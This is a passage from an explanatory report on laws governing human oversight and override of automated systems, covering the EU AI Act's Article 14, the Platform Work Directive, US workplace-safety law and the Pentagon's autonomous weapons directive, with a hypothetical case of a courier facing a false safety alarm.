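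A system can count as high-risk because the Act lists its use, or because it is a safety part of a product that already needs outside safety certification. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and for products to 2 August 2028. For the kinds of system that field workers meet, the position is roughly this:

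| System | Does Article 14 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Software that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour, or monitors and rates their performance | Usually | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that ranks emergency patients or dispatches ambulances | Usually | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety controls for road traffic or for water, gas and electricity supply | Usually | 2 December 2027 |
| A sepsis alert that counts as a medical device | If that class of device needs outside certification | 2 August 2028 |
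| Automatic brakes and airliner flight controls | Not directly, because vehicle and aviation law governs them | No date |
| Weapons | No, because the Act exempts military systems | No date |

A maker can claim an exemption for a system on the list by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Systems on the market before the relevant date are also generally exempt until the maker significantly changes their design. A hospital could therefore use an old alert for years after 2028 without Article 14 applying to that alert.

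The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A pump with a fixed dose limit would probably fall outside the definition, and so would MCAS, the 737 MAX software, even if the Act did not treat aviation separately. An operator who cannot override the software faces much the same problem whether or not it counts as AI.

Article 14 does not apply yet, so no authority has enforced it. Once it does, companies that break these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines may persuade makers to add override controls, but they will not make overseers better at spotting errors, which is Green's objection to such policies. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

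### The EU Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through an app or website, such as couriers and taxi drivers. Its rules on automated management protect these workers whether they are employees or self-employed. The rules do not protect cashiers or nurses who work directly for a shop or hospital.

Under Article 10 of the directive, platforms must have enough people to oversee their automated systems and evaluate the systems' effects on workers. These overseers must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing so. This protection covers only overseers, so a courier who ignores an instruction because she can see that it is mistaken cannot rely on it. Article 14 of the AI Act has no equivalent protection, though some workers, such as the cancer nurse Melissa Beebe,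 fear discipline.

A human must also make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that does her equal harm. She can then demand an explanation and ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the platform has violated her rights, it must correct the decision or compensate her. This process may save her livelihood, but it is too slow to fix problems during a shift.

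The directive became EU law in 2024, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to transpose it, or write it into national law, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Progress has been slow. Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported in August that the Czech government had published a draft but expected its main provisions to take effect only on 1 January 2027. Germany had published no draft by late September. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, passed a resolution on 25 September asking the government for a bill. Hungary had not started when CMS, a law firm, wrote its undated guide *From gig to guarantee*.

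When a member state is late in writing the directive into national law, its workers have less protection than the directive requires. A courier generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so in Germany she would have to rely on existing law until parliament implements the directive. The European Commission can take a late government to court, but workers' locked accounts stay locked in the meantime unless existing law helps them.

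The EU's data protection rules restrict important decisions that software makes alone, and drivers used them against Uber after it closed their accounts over suspected fraud. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in several of these decisions had been little more than symbolic. The ruling suggests that a company cannot satisfy European courts merely by having an employee approve what the software proposes. The drivers had lost their accounts years earlier, though, so this was a later correction rather than an override.

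### Workplace law in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives American employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure employees, even when software gives the orders. If an app kept sending warehouse staff into the path of forklifts, the employer would have to remove the danger. It could let staff override the app, but it could also reroute the forklifts. The duty protects employees, so it would not have helped Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who was worried about fluid in a patient's lungs.

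A federal regulation that the Supreme Court upheld in 1980 also protects some employees who refuse a dangerous task. The employee must reasonably fear death or serious injury, have too little time to get help from inspectors and, where possible, have asked the employer to fix the problem. Truck drivers have a somewhat broader right. Their employers may not punish them for refusing to drive a vehicle whose unsafe condition could seriously injure them or the public, if they asked for a repair and could not get one.

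A driver might use this right to refuse a truck that keeps braking at overpasses, but it gives her no way to control the truck if the brakes come on while she is on the motorway. The US standard for automatic braking in cars does not require a way to cancel a single activation, and California's driverless-car law gives firefighters a voice link instead of a way to control the car.

Some state laws are more useful to a worker who disagrees with a machine. In Texas, a nurse may refuse to do something that would violate the state's nursing rules if she explains her reason at the time, and her employer may not retaliate. The law does not mention AI, but it should apply whether an unsafe order came from a doctor or an algorithm. If Hart had worked in Texas, he could have argued that giving the fluids would have broken his duty to keep the patient safe. He would still have had to be confident,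 during the argument, that a nursing board would agree.

A California law in force since January 2022 protects warehouse workers from punishment for missing a quota that would have forced them to skip breaks or violate safety law. This removes one practical obstacle to overriding a quota. In 2024, the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for not giving workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Workers who do not know their quota would find it hard to prove that it was unlawful. Amazon denied having fixed quotas and appealed.

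### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. It defines an operator as the person who operates a weapon or platform. Weapons must clearly show their status and have clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commanders intended, it must stop or prompt a person for more input.

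People often assume that this means a human has to approve each attack. In 2021, a US colonel working on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, by a Washington think tank, called him "simply wrong". The 2023 directive has no such requirement either. It sorts weapons by what the operator does:

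- With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual targets or specific groups of targets.
- An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also does this, but lets the operator step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The definition of an operator-supervised weapon includes a test of whether the override works in time, which Article 14 lacks. But the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. "Appropriate levels" of judgement could mean that a commander chooses the area and the type of target beforehand and cannot call the weapon back afterwards.

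Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles can be exempt if the attack leaves little time to respond. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the approvals in an urgent military need. The exemption covers situations in which waiting for a person may be fatal, but a supervisor also has the least time to notice a mistake in those situations. Keeping a person in charge of target selection does not guarantee that mistakes are caught either. In 2003, Patriot crews in semi-automatic mode approved attacks on misidentified targets.

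These rules may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions, and no new version appears to have become public since. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, but it does not specify whether those people are at the scene. It clearly states that suppliers must not be able to disable a system that American forces depend on.

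CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new directive should also cover software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them. This would matter to an operator who controls only the last step, because she may be able to stop one drone while the software that chose the wrong target sends another.

Little public evidence shows how well the Pentagon follows its existing rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. An operator's reports of false alarms will achieve little if nobody collects them. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only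 three of its ten posts. The auditors were checking a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

### A courier who sees a false alarm

Suppose Marta delivers medicines by bicycle for a platform in an EU country that has transposed the directive. The app uses her phone's motion sensor to detect dangerous riding. When she crosses some cobblestones, it wrongly classifies the shaking as reckless swerving, requires her to rest for 20 minutes, and hides the customer's address. She knows at once that the alarm is false, and the customer needs his insulin.

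Under the Platform Work Directive, only a human can decide to suspend Marta's account. The platform could argue that a 20-minute rest is a safety measure, not a suspension, and it is unclear who would win. If the platform is right, the software is allowed to impose the rest by itself. Otherwise, somebody at a desk has to approve it, but that person may know nothing about the cobblestones. Marta can ask for an explanation of a suspension, but the reply may arrive days after the rest has ended.

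From December 2027, the app would probably also be a high-risk system under the AI Act, because it monitors how workers behave. The platform would then need an overseer who could cancel the order. Suppose it appoints one for 500 couriers, each of whom gets one alarm in an eight-hour shift. If checking an alarm takes three minutes, the overseer can check 160 of the 500 alarms. Marta could argue that this is not effective oversight, but she would have to take that argument to a regulator.

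In the United States, federal workplace-safety law protects only employees, and she might be an independent contractor. Even if she were an employee, making her wait would not violate her right to refuse dangerous work, because she wants to continue safe work.

The European rules allow a platform to assign oversight to the couriers themselves, with training and a button that cancels the rest order, and to review their decisions afterwards. Marta would then have the powers in Article 14 and could use them before the insulin was late.
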